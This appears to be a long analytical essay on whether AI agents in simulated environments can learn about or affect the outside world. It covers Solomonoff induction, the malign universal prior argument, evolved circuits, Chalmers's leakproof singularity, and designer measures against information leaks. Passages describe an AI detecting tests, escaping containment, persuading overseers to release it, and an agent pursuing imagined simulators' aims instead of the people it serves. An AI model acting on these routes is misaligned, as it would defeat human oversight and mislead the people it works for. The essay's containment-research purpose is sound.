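Suppose general relativity takes 200 more bits to state than constant downward acceleration. Both predict the same pixels, so the three frames do nothing to offset those extra bits, and the odds against general relativity stay at 2²⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10⁶⁰ to 1. More frames of the same kind wouldn't change the odds.

Nobody knows the true value of k. One reader argued that a mind fluent in curved geometry might find general relativity about as simple as Newton's law, because simplicity depends on the length of the law, not the effort of computing its consequences. If the difference were only ten bits, the odds against general relativity would be about 1,000 to 1, and one could fairly say the theory was under consideration. Its probability would still come entirely from its simplicity, because the apple provided no evidence for it.

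### The cost of the camera

A law of gravity alone doesn't predict any pixels. To get from the law to a picture, a reasoner also has to specify a planet, an apple, a light source, a camera and the way the camera turns light into numbers. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a complete theory needs this second part, which locates the observer in the world that the laws describe. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) gives his rule for choosing between theories, which is to minimise

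length of the laws + length of the instructions for finding the observer's data

Without the second term, the best theory would be a trivial program that writes out every possible string of bits, because any picture appears somewhere in its output. But the instructions for finding one particular million-bit picture in that output would be about a million bits long, so the program would save nothing.

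In the discussion of titotal's essay, one reader guessed that modern physics would fit in less than a kilobyte, and that a few pictures contain megabytes. Another replied that the rules connecting physics to pixels would take far more bits than physics itself. The first reader thought these rules might take about a megabyte. A reasoner that counted the bits for both might therefore prefer cruder laws with a simpler connection to the pixels, such as a rule that red patches accelerate down the grid, which doesn't have to describe a camera or a planet.

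If the connecting rules take 8 million bits to state, as guessed above, and each compressed frame contains 800,000 bits, then three frames contain only 2.4 million bits, and even perfect predictions couldn't save enough bits to offset the rules. If the full theory saved 100,000 bits per frame compared with the red-patch rule, it would give the shorter total description after 80 frames, or less than three seconds of video. These figures are only illustrative, and rival theories would need some of the same bits, since all of them have to describe the spots on the apple. Still, the figures suggest that both sides were partly right. A superintelligence might need only seconds of video to become confident of a three-dimensional world with a camera in it, but years of video of falling apples would not favour general relativity over constant acceleration.

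### Two unlabelled files

In 2022, users of the discussion forum LessWrong tested how well people could decode data from an unknown source. *Contest*, posted on 27 June, offered a file that was supposedly a message from aliens. Readers had two weeks to find the process that had generated it, and they found it in two days.

The first six bytes in each group of eight often matched those in the group before. One reader interpreted each group as a standard 64-bit floating-point number, and all 2,095 values fell between −4 and 4.2, starting with 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65 and 1.05. Readers noticed that some numbers were half of earlier ones and that others came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15. The winner found the rule the original program used to build the list. It reads its own list from the start, and when the next two numbers, a and b, are both small, it adds ab + 1, a − b and b − a to the end.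 Otherwise it adds half of a. The winner's short program reproduced the file exactly.

One critic was disappointed with the encoding, which any programmer might think to try, and set a harder test called *Eavesdropping on Aliens*. Its file of simulated measurements from an alien sensor had 16,800,688 bits, almost exactly as many as the first four grids in Yudkowsky's story.

One reader got a recognisable picture of a bismuth crystal from the file within an hour and a half. The reader noticed that the file consisted largely of seven-bit groups, opened it in an image editor as if it were a raw photograph, and tried taking every fourth group. By the next day the reader had worked out nearly everything else. The last bit of each group was a parity bit, which engineers add to detect transmission errors. Each of the 600,000 pixels took up four groups and recorded only one colour, in the mosaic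 pattern that digital cameras use. The reader also recovered the formula for the artificial noise.

The solver relied on a great deal of human knowledge. Parity bits, colour mosaics and image editors are human inventions, and the solver recognised bismuth from having seen it before. A reverse image search then found the stock photograph used to make the file. The story's scientists had none of these advantages, so the quick solution is weak evidence that they could have succeeded.

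The contest also tested a prediction by the person whose claim had prompted it, that anyone who understood such data could write a program that stored the file in less space by modelling the scene. The best general-purpose compressor reduced the original file to 760,584 bytes, and the solver's purpose-built program reduced it to 712,439, about 6% less. Random noise accounted for about 465,000 of the remaining bytes. The solver said that the program contained useful information about the file format but no useful representation of the crystal. For a single picture, a three-dimensional model of the crystal would have taken more bits than it saved, which is consistent with the argument about the camera.

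The solver did learn something about the people behind the file, and called the data "way too human to be convincing". Faint square blocks showed that the picture had once been a JPEG, and the noise was too regular to have come from a real sensor.

Part of this decoding can be done with mathematics. *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023) reports on a method that looks for order in a string of bits to find the number and size of the message's dimensions. Its example is the 1,679-bit message that astronomers sent from the Arecibo telescope in 1974. Because 1,679 is 23 × 73, the bits can fill only one shape of rectangle more than one cell wide.

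### Enough evidence, too many hypotheses

A third file shows that a short explanation can be very hard to find. The program behind *Challenge* was about as short as the one in the first contest and used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists. But it ran for nearly ten minutes, so its output had no simple relation to its first steps. Its creator said he would be "shocked" if anyone solved it, and as of May 2024 no one had posted a solution in the discussion.

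The file contained more than enough evidence for an ideal reasoner. Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence one bit at a time, and its error at each step is the probability it did not assign to the correct next bit. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), if a program of K bits generates the sequence, these errors add up to at most K ln 2, however long the sequence is. For a program of 10,000 bits, that limit is about 6,900. Someone who guessed by flipping a coin would reach that total in fewer than 14,000 bits, and one of the grids in Yudkowsky's story has over four million bits.

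No computer can carry out the method exactly. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that both Solomonoff's prior and the length of the shortest program for a string are incomputable. A computer could crudely approximate the method by trying programs in order of length, but there are about 1.8 × 10⁷² possible programs of 30 bytes. Testing them all at a billion billion per second would take about 4 × 10³⁶ times the age of the universe. A superintelligence would use shortcuts, as human scientists do, and nobody knows how good those shortcuts could get.

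Approximations can also fail badly. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors that differ from the ideal one by a small amount η, and proves that for some worlds the total error can be as large as a constant times

K + η × 2ᴷ

With η at one millionth and K at only 50 bits, the second term is about a billion. The proof constructs a predictor whose mistakes fall in histories that actually occur but to which the ideal method assigns very low probability. This is a worst case and is little guide to typical ones, but it rules out any general guarantee that a nearly ideal reasoner learns nearly as fast as an ideal one.

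Accurate prediction does not require knowing the right law either. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learned to predict planets' paths accurately. When the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied "a nonsensical law of gravitation". More data would probably not have fixed this, since *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted with training sets as large as 20 billion tokens. The network was small by current standards, so this isn't evidence about a superintelligence.

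### Simulated apples and real photographs

titotal illustrated his essay with two pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, and asked readers to think how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from them. Near the end he revealed that both were computer graphics. The programs that made them contained neither Einstein's theory nor Newton's law of gravity, so no amount of intelligence could have found either at work in the pictures.

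The same is true of an apple in a robot simulator. The program adds a constant downward acceleration at every step, but there is no planet below the floor. A perfect reasoner watching the apple would conclude that things accelerate downwards at a constant rate, which is the correct law of its world.

Gravity in the Go1's simulator has to accelerate objects at about 9.8 metres per second squared, because the real robot will walk on Earth. To three digits, that number carries about ten bits of information about the outside world. An agent could measure this acceleration relative to the length of the robot's legs and the time between its control steps, but without other knowledge it couldn't tell whether the number described a real planet or was chosen arbitrarily.

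Some readers argued that even computer graphics reveal something about reality, because someone had to model the apple on a real one. A reasoner could ask what sort of world contains people who make pictures of round red objects with stalks. The designers' choices are indeed evidence, which is why davidad preferred randomly shaped objects. But a picture of an apple is much better evidence of what fruit looks like in the designers' world than of how gravity works there.

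A real photograph carries information that nobody chose to include. The colours of a bismuth crystal come from light interfering in a thin layer of oxide on its surface, and one contestant thought that a picture of one would reveal more about physics than a falling apple. If designers used that picture as a texture on a simulated wall, an agent could in principle study real optics from it. The agent would first have to notice that the colours on this wall follow different rules from the light in the rest of its world. Shrinking and compressing the picture would destroy some of the fine detail, as it did for the contestants.

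A language model wouldn't need to derive any of this. Its training text covers general relativity, so it can skip the hard part of the problem, which is finding the theory among all possible ones. A few bits from the photograph could be enough for it to recognise bismuth and recall what people have written about its colours.

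## Whether an agent must know about the outside world before it can affect it

An agent that recognised bismuth on a simulated wall would learn something about the real world but be no closer to changing it. People often assume that an agent must first discover that it is in a simulation, and then work out what lies outside, before it can cause trouble there. If that were always true, designers could prevent every effect on the outside world by keeping out every fact about it.

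A more careful version of the claim covers only the effects an agent intends. To affect the outside world intentionally, an agent needs the idea that an outside world exists, a channel to it, and a good enough model of what its outputs do there. The claim does not cover unintended effects, such as those of the finished Go1 controller, which can walk a real robot across grass although its network has no concept of grass.

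### Circuits that used physics nobody had described

Two experiments with evolved electronics show that a system can behave usefully without any knowledge. Thompson presented the first at a conference in 1996 and published it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). He used a program to evolve a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit was supposed to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other.

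Thompson used a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. A program controlled 100 of the cells through a string of 1,800 bits. It started with 50 random strings, loaded each one into the real chip, scored the resulting circuit on ten half-second tones, and bred new strings from the best. The task would have been easy with a clock, but the circuit had none, and a signal passes through each cell in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors.

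Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing as many as he could at constant values without spoiling the result. Only 32 cells had to stay active, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. Fixing one of these still badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

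The circuit also depended on the temperature of the laboratory. It worked across the roughly 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but it made mistakes when Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows. When he loaded the circuit into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and another hundred generations restored perfect performance. He suspected it might fail on a second chip of the same type, but he did not test that in this experiment.

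The second experiment was meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady, repeating signal. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a network of transistors that instead picked up radio waves from nearby PCs. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), the hum of a nearby computer went straight through the circuit to the oscilloscope, where it looked like the circuit's own signal. The metal tracks on the circuit board apparently served as an antenna. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) notes that such a circuit may stop working away from its source of noise.

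Neither circuit represented a temperature or a PC. The search kept whatever scored well, as it did with the hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes.

### Why a digital simulation is different

Both results depended on testing the circuits in real hardware. A circuit simulator computes each voltage from equations, which don't include interference from a computer across the room unless a programmer adds it.

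Ordinary digital hardware also suppresses small physical effects. A logic gate pushes its output close to one of two voltages, so noise of a few millivolts disappears at the next gate, and a clock makes the circuit wait until the voltages have settled. Thompson's chip was digital, but he used no clock and let the gates feed back into each other, so they could act as analogue components, with voltages between those two levels.

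The Go1 policy's leg movements change which numbers the GPU multiplies, and this may slightly change the radio noise that the GPU gives off. But the noise affects neither the observations nor the reward, so training can't favour movements that produce more of it.

This protection ends once somebody scores the agent by what happens outside the simulation. A researcher who tries 20 trained policies on the real robot and keeps the best is selecting for an effect in the real world. If a company scored an agent by how long visitors watched its demonstration, training could favour behaviour that holds people's attention. This behaviour would look deliberate even if the agent had no concept of people.

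### Real effects of a false belief

An agent can also affect the outside world while believing it is still in a test. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that models under test had reached real systems through misconfigured environments. A model that mistook such a system for part of the test would have meant to get into it, but not to affect anyone in the real world.

This possibility weakens the first part of the precondition claim. An agent needs the idea of an outside world only if it specifically wants to affect something outside its environment. If it only wants to get into a particular computer, a good model of computers is enough, because the same actions work on a real computer and a faithful imitation. Believing that nothing is real could make the agent less careful.

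### Knowledge without a channel

Learning the name of its processor doesn't give an agent a way to affect the outside world. If the Go1 policy somehow contained the fact that its host is an A100, its outputs would still be twelve target joint positions, and no sequence of leg movements in an ordinary physics engine sends an email or changes a file.

Knowing the host's processor model is more useful to a coding agent, which could look up the chip's known flaws. But the agent could already affect things outside its environment by running programs on the host before it identified the chip. The knowledge might help it do more. Similarly, an agent can't use a password for an operator's account if it has no way to log in. The employee's name that OpenClaw found in AISI's sandbox could have an effect outside only if the agent passed it on, for instance in the report it wrote for staff.

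That report illustrates how any useful system can affect the outside world through the people who read its output and act on it. Designers can disconnect the network and remove every other program from the machine, but there would be no reason to run the agent if nobody used the results. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who want to know what someone would write after thinking alone in a sealed room for a year, and who ask a prediction system instead of waiting. The system has no arms and no network, but its prediction influences what they do next.

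An agent can have large effects on the outside world even through a narrow channel. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, yet a company might build a factory because of it. To use such a channel deliberately, an agent needs some idea of how readers respond. A language model has learned a great deal about that from its training text, while an agent trained in a world of randomly shaped objects has not, though its output could still mislead a reader by accident.

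### Reasoners inside someone else's prediction

The hardest case for the precondition claim involves reasoners who have no human text, no forgotten files and no clock. According to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described them in a 2016 blog post. He argued that the universal prior, the starting probabilities that Solomonoff induction uses, may be "malign", meaning that its predictions could serve the aims of beings other than the person who asked for them. The argument is now better known by the title of Xu's later essay, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

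Suppose a civilisation points a camera at something important and uses the universal prior to predict what the camera will record next. The method considers every program whose output matches the recording so far. As with the theories of the falling apple, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, but its running time has no effect. Some of the short programs simulate entire universes and output what happens at one spot. Xu estimates that about 16 bytes might be enough to specify the Game of Life (a cellular automaton), a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading one cell at intervals. A more cautious range for such universes is 10 to 1,000 bytes.

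The inhabitants of one of these universes could discover that its laws are very simple and conclude that their world may be a program in somebody's predictor. They would try to work out which civilisations use such predictors, which decisions depend on them, and where in their universe a short program would look for its output. There they would write the recording they expect the camera to have made, followed by a continuation that suits their aims. If they guessed correctly, their program would still match the real recording when the important decision came, and the false continuation would influence the prediction.

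For example, Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 each hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could control the program's output by moving iron. The program is too long to have much weight, so anyone seriously trying this would look for places that a shorter program might read. In the Game of Life, these might be the cells near the original pattern.

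Christiano retold the argument as a story in the discussion of Cohen's *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. In the story, the inhabitants never get feedback on whether their efforts work. Their main clue is that their physics is a tiny program of a kind that computer scientists tend to invent. They can get this design clue without any leak from the host. They learn everything else by simulating huge numbers of civilisations and studying how those civilisations make predictions.

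The inhabitants would therefore meet all three conditions of the precondition claim. They would have the idea of an outside world, a channel to it, and a model of what their output does, even though the run itself gave them no information about the outside.

### Could they outweigh the honest program?

The inhabitants matter only if their program has at least a fair share of the total weight. Its main rival is the honest program, which simulates the real universe and reads the real camera. The two lengths are roughly

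honest program: laws of the real universe + directions to the camera

inhabitants' program: laws of their universe + directions to their message

The inhabitants' program also loses weight because they have to guess which recording to write. This costs them another

log₂(1 ÷ the chance that they write this recording)

bits. Suppose the laws are equally long in both cases, the directions to the camera take 300 bits, the directions to the message take 200, and the guess costs 80. The inhabitants then come out 20 bits ahead, which gives their program about a million times the weight of the honest one. If the guess costs 110 bits instead, the honest program wins by about a thousand to one. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on quantities that nobody knows.

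Christiano expects the directions to the camera to be long, because a camera is an arbitrary object on one of a vast number of planets. The inhabitants can put their message wherever it is easiest to find. They can also ignore cameras that nobody uses for anything important. Xu guesses that they would care about only between one universe in a million and one in a billion, and about one decision in a thousand. Concentrating on those would multiply their weight there by a billion to a trillion, a gain of 30 to 40 bits. They needn't make the attempt a high priority, since a civilisation that makes it with a probability of 1% loses only 7 bits.

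### Objections and replies

Xu responds to the objection that a program that predicts correctly and then lies seems to need more instructions than one that only predicts correctly. Xu argues that the instructions contain only simple laws of physics and that the plan to deceive arises later in the minds of the inhabitants, just as people came up with chess even though the laws of physics don't include its rules.

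Different civilisations might also push a prediction in opposite directions and cancel each other out. But the simplest universe could outweigh all the others, since weight falls so steeply with length. According to Xu, even a hundred equally influential civilisations could avoid this if each acted with a probability of 1%, which would give each a hundredth of the influence on average.

Cohen's objection is more serious. The instructions that read a simulated world can be completely independent of those that run it, so the inhabitants can't observe where their output comes from. In Cohen's example, a small machine has 80 output instructions, and each is equally likely to write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That makes 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Intelligence can't reduce this uncertainty, because nothing in the inhabitants' world depends on the answer. The program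 is no more likely to read a place that matters in their physics than any other place.

Christiano agreed that the inhabitants could do no better than to know the true distribution of output rules, but said that most rules produce gibberish, which the predictor discards because it doesn't match the recording. Among the rules that produce something sensible, what matters is how many read an ordinary camera and how many read something a whole civilisation can arrange, such as the highest-energy events in the universe or the pattern of star-sized clumps of matter. He thinks the inhabitants have a huge advantage here, partly because they can write in many places at once. He accepted that an early camera also has advantages, because its world contains fewer other interesting things for a simple rule to find, but he considered these advantages small. The two of them disagreed about how many programs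 of each kind there are, and both relied on judgement without counting them.

The inhabitants might also decide that the attempt is too risky. If their universe keeps running only while its output matches the camera's recording, a false prediction could end it.

nostalgebraist raised a different problem. No computer can calculate the universal prior, so the inhabitants of a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate civilisations that use a practical substitute. But practical methods favour programs that give answers quickly, and a program that has to run a universe until life evolves is extremely slow. The inhabitants could therefore influence the ideal method without being able to work out what to write, whereas they could understand the practical methods but have little influence on them.

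A commenter answered that a rough understanding is often enough. For example, one of ten experts who advise a government can guess what will win its trust without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist replied that an approximation can leave out the thing that matters. For example, a model that ignores the very thin layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing gets the forces on the wing wrong. Defenders of the argument therefore need to show that the inhabitants can understand a predictor well enough to steer it with far less computation than the predictor uses.

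In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) moves from scepticism to thinking that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its data come from a sensor attached to a thinking machine. They might come from the inside of a star, so the honest program needs extra bits to specify that they come from such a sensor. A program describing a universe whose inhabitants care only about influencing decision-makers includes much of that information without extra bits.

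Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, adds that such a civilisation could run a trillion simulations of the predictor's world. Together, the simulations would have about as much weight as the original even if each took 40 more bits to specify, because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion.

But Wyeth also lists the conditions the argument requires. The other universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enormous computing power. The predictor's universe must also be computable, and the predictor must be able to reason about the inhabitants. Each important moment that passes without interference also makes such inhabitants less likely. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. Xu's objection to such lists is that a single suitable universe would be enough.

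### From ideal predictors to real agents

Xu accepts that the argument may not matter in the real world, because the universal prior is so hard to compute, but mentions that Christiano has made roughly the same case about the assumptions built into neural networks. Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the argument doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction and can be replaced by a more general one.

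A reviewer of Xu's essay suggested that the essential features are a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations, and enough reasoning power to study which universes are likely to exist. In the reviewer's story, a highly intelligent being wakes up in a chalk circle, and seven wizards ask it to save their world. It wonders why it is this being and not a milkmaid or a lump of water, and decides the best explanation is that it is in a simulation built around its point of view. It then estimates what the simulators want and sets out to do that instead of helping the wizards.

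One commenter in the discussion doubted that reasoning of this kind would move anyone to act, because people care far more about the person in front of them than about a chain of abstract hypotheses. The commenter said that no such argument would persuade them to stab a relative. The reviewer answered that people have done very strange things because they believed that gods would send them to heaven or hell. Human examples can't settle how an AI system would behave, since its developers may not give it anything like an attachment to family.

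An agent in the being's position could affect the outside world even if it were wrong about its simulators. If it changed its behaviour to please simulators that didn't exist, and people relied on its output, the change would still have consequences outside, though probably not the ones it intended.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

An agent can affect the outside world by accident without knowing about it, as Bird and Layzell's transistors did when they passed on a signal from a nearby computer. It does need an outward channel, and knowledge has no outside effect without one. Any such channel is enough for some effect, however trivial. Every running agent has at least a trivial channel because its computer gives off heat.

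To affect the outside world deliberately, an agent needs an output channel that can produce the effect and some model of what its outputs do. That model can come from training text or, if Christiano is right, from reasoning about which civilisations are likely to exist. The agent needs to believe in an outside world only if it specifically aims to affect one, since it can break into a real computer on purpose while thinking the computer is simulated. None of these three conditions is sufficient alone. An agent that meets all three can make an informed attempt, but the attempt can still fail if, for example, a reader ignores its advice. Knowing the host's processor is generally neither necessary nor sufficient, although an attack on a flaw in one particular chip may depend on it.

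## How designers can limit what the agent learns

Designers still have good reasons to keep facts about the outside world from an agent. A password or an employee's name could help it do more through a channel it already has, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. No single measure closes every inward channel, so designers have to combine several:

| Measure | What it hides from the agent | What remains open |
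|---|---|---|
| Fix the length of each time step | How fast the host is running | Threads that finish in a different order, as may have happened in CARLA |
| Choose the seed by hand instead of from the system clock | When the run began | Variation that doesn't come from the seed, such as changes in rounding |
| Give the agent a clock that counts only simulated events | How long calculations take | Anything else that keeps pace with host time, such as a parallel task |
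| Add numbers in a fixed order | The machine's load and number of cores | Processors that round differently even in the same order |
| Use exact arithmetic | Differences in rounding between processors | Calculations the exact method doesn't cover, including programs the agent writes |
| Use error-correcting memory | Most hardware faults | Rare silent errors |
| Replace hardware names and version strings with generic ones | The processor, the cloud provider and the approximate date | The same facts in other files, and arithmetic that contradicts a false name |
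| Disconnect the network | Outside clocks, web pages and the internet address | Files already inside, and anything learned in training |
| Screen files, pictures and sounds | Names, places and brands | Facts the task requires, and the clue of a suspiciously bare environment |

Some of these measures achieve little alone. For example, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that GPU image generators can give different results even with a fixed seed, because their output also depends on the batch.

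The way designers compile a program also affects what the agent can learn. *Reproducible floating-point results* (2024), a proposal for the C++ programming language, includes a short calculation whose exact answer is 0.1. The program prints 0.0999997 when compiled with Nvidia's compiler, 0.0999999 when compiled with another compiler, Clang, and 0.1 when Clang is set to optimise for Intel's Skylake processors. These digits are a clue to the host's processor if the software is recompiled to suit each host, but only to the designer's choice of compiler if every machine runs the same compiled file.

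### Checking the result on two machines

Designers can test their precautions by running the same simulation on two different machines. They record the agent's actions in one run, replay those actions on both machines with the same program and seed, and compare every observation bit by bit. Replaying recorded actions tests the environment separately from the agent, whose actions could otherwise differ between machines because of rounding in its own computations. Once the observations match, designers can repeat the comparison with the agent running.

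This takes little storage. The Go1's 48 numbers fill 192 bytes, so an hour of walking at 50 steps per second produces about 35 megabytes. The first difference is the most useful for finding the cause, because it may have led to the later ones.

If even one bit of the observations differs between runs, something about the host has affected them, which is a possible leak, although the agent may be unable to interpret it. If every bit matches, the result covers only the machines, loads and actions that the designers tried. They should therefore use processors from different manufacturers, with different numbers of cores and driver versions, and run the simulation both on an idle machine and alongside demanding programs. Driver versions matter because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a driver may translate a GPU program into its final form only when the program loads, so a driver update can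 change the results of an unedited program.

Designers still need this check when they use a library's "deterministic mode". According to Yang and colleagues, PyTorch guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform. Intel's oneMKL library repeats its results only if the executable, the processor instructions it uses and the number of threads all stay the same.

*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated a language-model computation on Nvidia's GH200 hardware, only 30% of positions in the text matched bit for bit. PyTorch's deterministic mode didn't fix this. The researchers traced the mismatches to one method of computing attention in cuDNN, Nvidia's neural network library. With that method switched off, every position matched, even between separate computers of the same type, and the model ran no slower. The researchers' records don't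 show whether other types of hardware would give the same bits.

A rare difference can easily escape a short test. Suppose a heavy load changes an observation in 0.3% of runs. The chance that 100 runs all match is

0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

so designers would probably miss the leak. About 1,000 runs would reduce that chance to 5%.

Analysing the code can cover cases that testing misses. Yang and colleagues built a tool that checks whether two compiled GPU programs always return the same bits. It sometimes fails to recognise a matching pair, but by design it never approves a pair that differs. However, it works on the last readable form of the code, and the manufacturer's software can still reorder additions after that.

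Blockchains, which davidad cites as a precedent for determinism, in effect run the two-machine check all the time, but executing a smart contract is far simpler than training a neural network on GPUs.

### What determinism costs

Making results independent of batch size slows computation, but estimates of the slowdown vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Thinking Machines Lab's code, which was not fully optimised, multiplied matrices about 20% slower than Nvidia's cuBLAS. The slowdown was greater for complete answers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives an overhead of about 61.5% for the original method and about 34% after the SGLang team built it into their software.

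Some slowdowns are much larger. *CoRun* (2026) measured matrix multiplications that took up to 36.2 times as long with batch-independent code, and the slowdown grew with the length of the sums. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens per second. Adding one request that required determinism forced the whole batch to use the slower code, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second.

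Both papers propose ways to make output deterministic with less overhead. CoRun pads every batch to the same shape, because most fast GPU programs give a token the same result at any position in a batch of fixed shape. LLM-42 generates text with the fast code, checks it against a reproducible calculation and rolls back if the two disagree, so only requests that need determinism add this overhead.

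Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) reduced the slowdown further in *Detent*. They noticed that many fast GPU programs already give results that don't depend on the batch, but that the server selects between these programs according to batch size. Their system fixes the selection in advance. On two large models, each spread over four H100s, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

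Xin and colleagues also found that nobody can tell from the source code which GPU programs will give identical results. Two settings gave different results for 31 of 32 token probabilities in one case, while 18 settings all agreed bit for bit in another. Their guarantee applies to one deployment at a time, so it would hide other users' traffic from an agent but not the type of GPU.

Training can also be deterministic, as davidad had expected. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that the company's GPU programs give repeatable, batch-independent results in both training and use, with "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek did this to make debugging easier and keep the model's behaviour consistent. Yang and colleagues explain that the company replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library. It also had each part of the GPU store its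 partial sum separately, then added the sums in a fixed order instead of the order they arrived in.

A fixed order isn't enough to make GPUs from different manufacturers agree, because they also round intermediate results differently. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, solved this for a four-bit number format by avoiding the rounding. Each number in this format is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, multiplied by a scale that it shares with 31 others. In a suitable common unit, every product p of two such numbers is a whole number. The GPU's running total holds 24 binary digits, so it never needs to round if

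|p₁| + |p₂| + … + |pₙ| < 2²⁴

Every partial sum is then exact, so the order of addition makes no difference. If all the scales were equal, the largest product would be 12 × 12 = 144 units, and a sum of 116,000 products would stay within the limit. Unequal scales use up the digits faster, but in the researchers' training data 24 digits were enough for 99.2% of matrix results. CertiSum uses a quick test to find results that are certain to be exact, and calculates the others with a slower exact method.

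In a 200-step training run of an 8-billion-parameter model, an AMD MI350X and an Nvidia GB200 produced bit-for-bit identical results. On the AMD chips, making the results match exactly added 11.8% to 60.5% to the time per step for larger inputs and up to 77.3% for smaller ones. Rhyner and colleagues note that an earlier system for repeating training on different hardware took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training.

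Determinism on one type of machine is therefore already practical for a large AI company, and hiding the hardware's manufacturer is possible with noticeable overhead. These measurements all come from neural networks, and the overhead could be quite different for a GPU physics engine like the Go1's.

### A clock that stops

Cloudflare runs customers' programs on servers around the world and restricts those programs' access to clocks. It keeps thousands of customers' programs ready on each machine, often within the same process, so a Spectre attack could let one customer read another's data.

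Cloudflare's *Security model* explains that when a program asks for the time, it gets the time of its last input or output. If it reads the clock before and after running a calculation a million times, the two readings are identical. Cloudflare's *Performance and timers* describes the same restriction on a second timer. Programs also can't run parallel threads or share memory, which they could use to improvise a clock, and they can reach the network only through other processes.

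Cloudflare stops the clock instead of making it inaccurate because an attacker can average out random errors. Suppose each reading has a random error of about one millisecond, and the attacker wants to detect a difference of 100 nanoseconds, which is 10,000 times smaller. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so the attacker needs roughly 10,000², or 100 million, measurements. If each measurement takes one millisecond, they would take about 28 hours in total.

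Stopping the clock a program can read doesn't prevent another computer from timing the program's replies. Cloudflare's own tests had not produced a working attack of this kind, but Cloudflare later reported that researchers had used a remote timer to leak protected data, as did eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker*.

Designers of a simulation can restrict timing information more than Cloudflare does, since programs running on Cloudflare can still read the real time whenever a message arrives. Designers can make a simulated agent's clock count only the agent's own steps, and they can leave out a network so that the agent can't get timings from another computer.

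### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

A stopped clock hides only the host machine from the agent. The philosopher David Chalmers also considered how to hide the people outside. *The leakproof singularity* (2009) reports a talk in which he proposed creating AI in simulated worlds with no external input and no "red pills", meaning actions that lead out of the simulation (the term comes from the film *The Matrix*). He also advised going slowly.

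Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, concludes that a virtual world from which nothing can leak out is impossible, or at least pointless. Such a world would let people check whether an AI is benign before they give it access to the real world. But people have to observe the AI for it to be of any use, and what they observe affects them. They can also let it out, and an AI far more intelligent than humans could work out what to say to persuade them. If it had read human texts, it could model their psychology without ever talking to them, and behave in a way that made them want to release it.

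Designers have to stop information from leaking into the simulation. Chalmers would allow no communication with the AI and give it no access to information about humans. He would also minimise quirks in the world's design and any hint that somebody designed it. According to a report of his talk, the AI must not be able to detect its observers' reactions either. This is hard because observers send information in when they adjust the world after each run or keep only the agents they like.

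Chalmers didn't think these precautions would contain a superintelligence. It might find hints that the designers had missed, or plan for the mere possibility that designers exist. He called the leakproof singularity "an unattainable ideal" and wrote that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. He doesn't explain how it could plan an escape knowing only that designers might exist. Christiano's malign-prior argument is the most detailed attempt to explain this.

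Chalmers was more optimistic about earlier, weaker systems. He expected an initial period in which people could safely observe them, and he thought a virtual world was almost certainly safer than a robot body. If the systems turned out well, people could allow limited communication, and later give them bodies and access to their own code. If not, people could leave them isolated or slow the simulation. He was reluctant to switch it off, because he thought that would be a form of genocide if the systems were conscious.

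He also suggested running the agents' minds separately from the world's physics, as most virtual worlds do. This saves computation and makes it harder for an agent to study or improve itself. An agent that examined its own body would find no brain, and would probably conclude that mind and matter are separate. However, the missing brain is the kind of design quirk he wanted to minimise.

### Cannell's simbox

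Jake Cannell's main aim in his 2022 proposal, *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, is instead to test whether an AI design produces agents that care about others. An agent's behaviour is poor evidence of this if the agent knows it is being tested. His "simbox", short for simulation sandbox, is a world whose inhabitants never find out that it is simulated.

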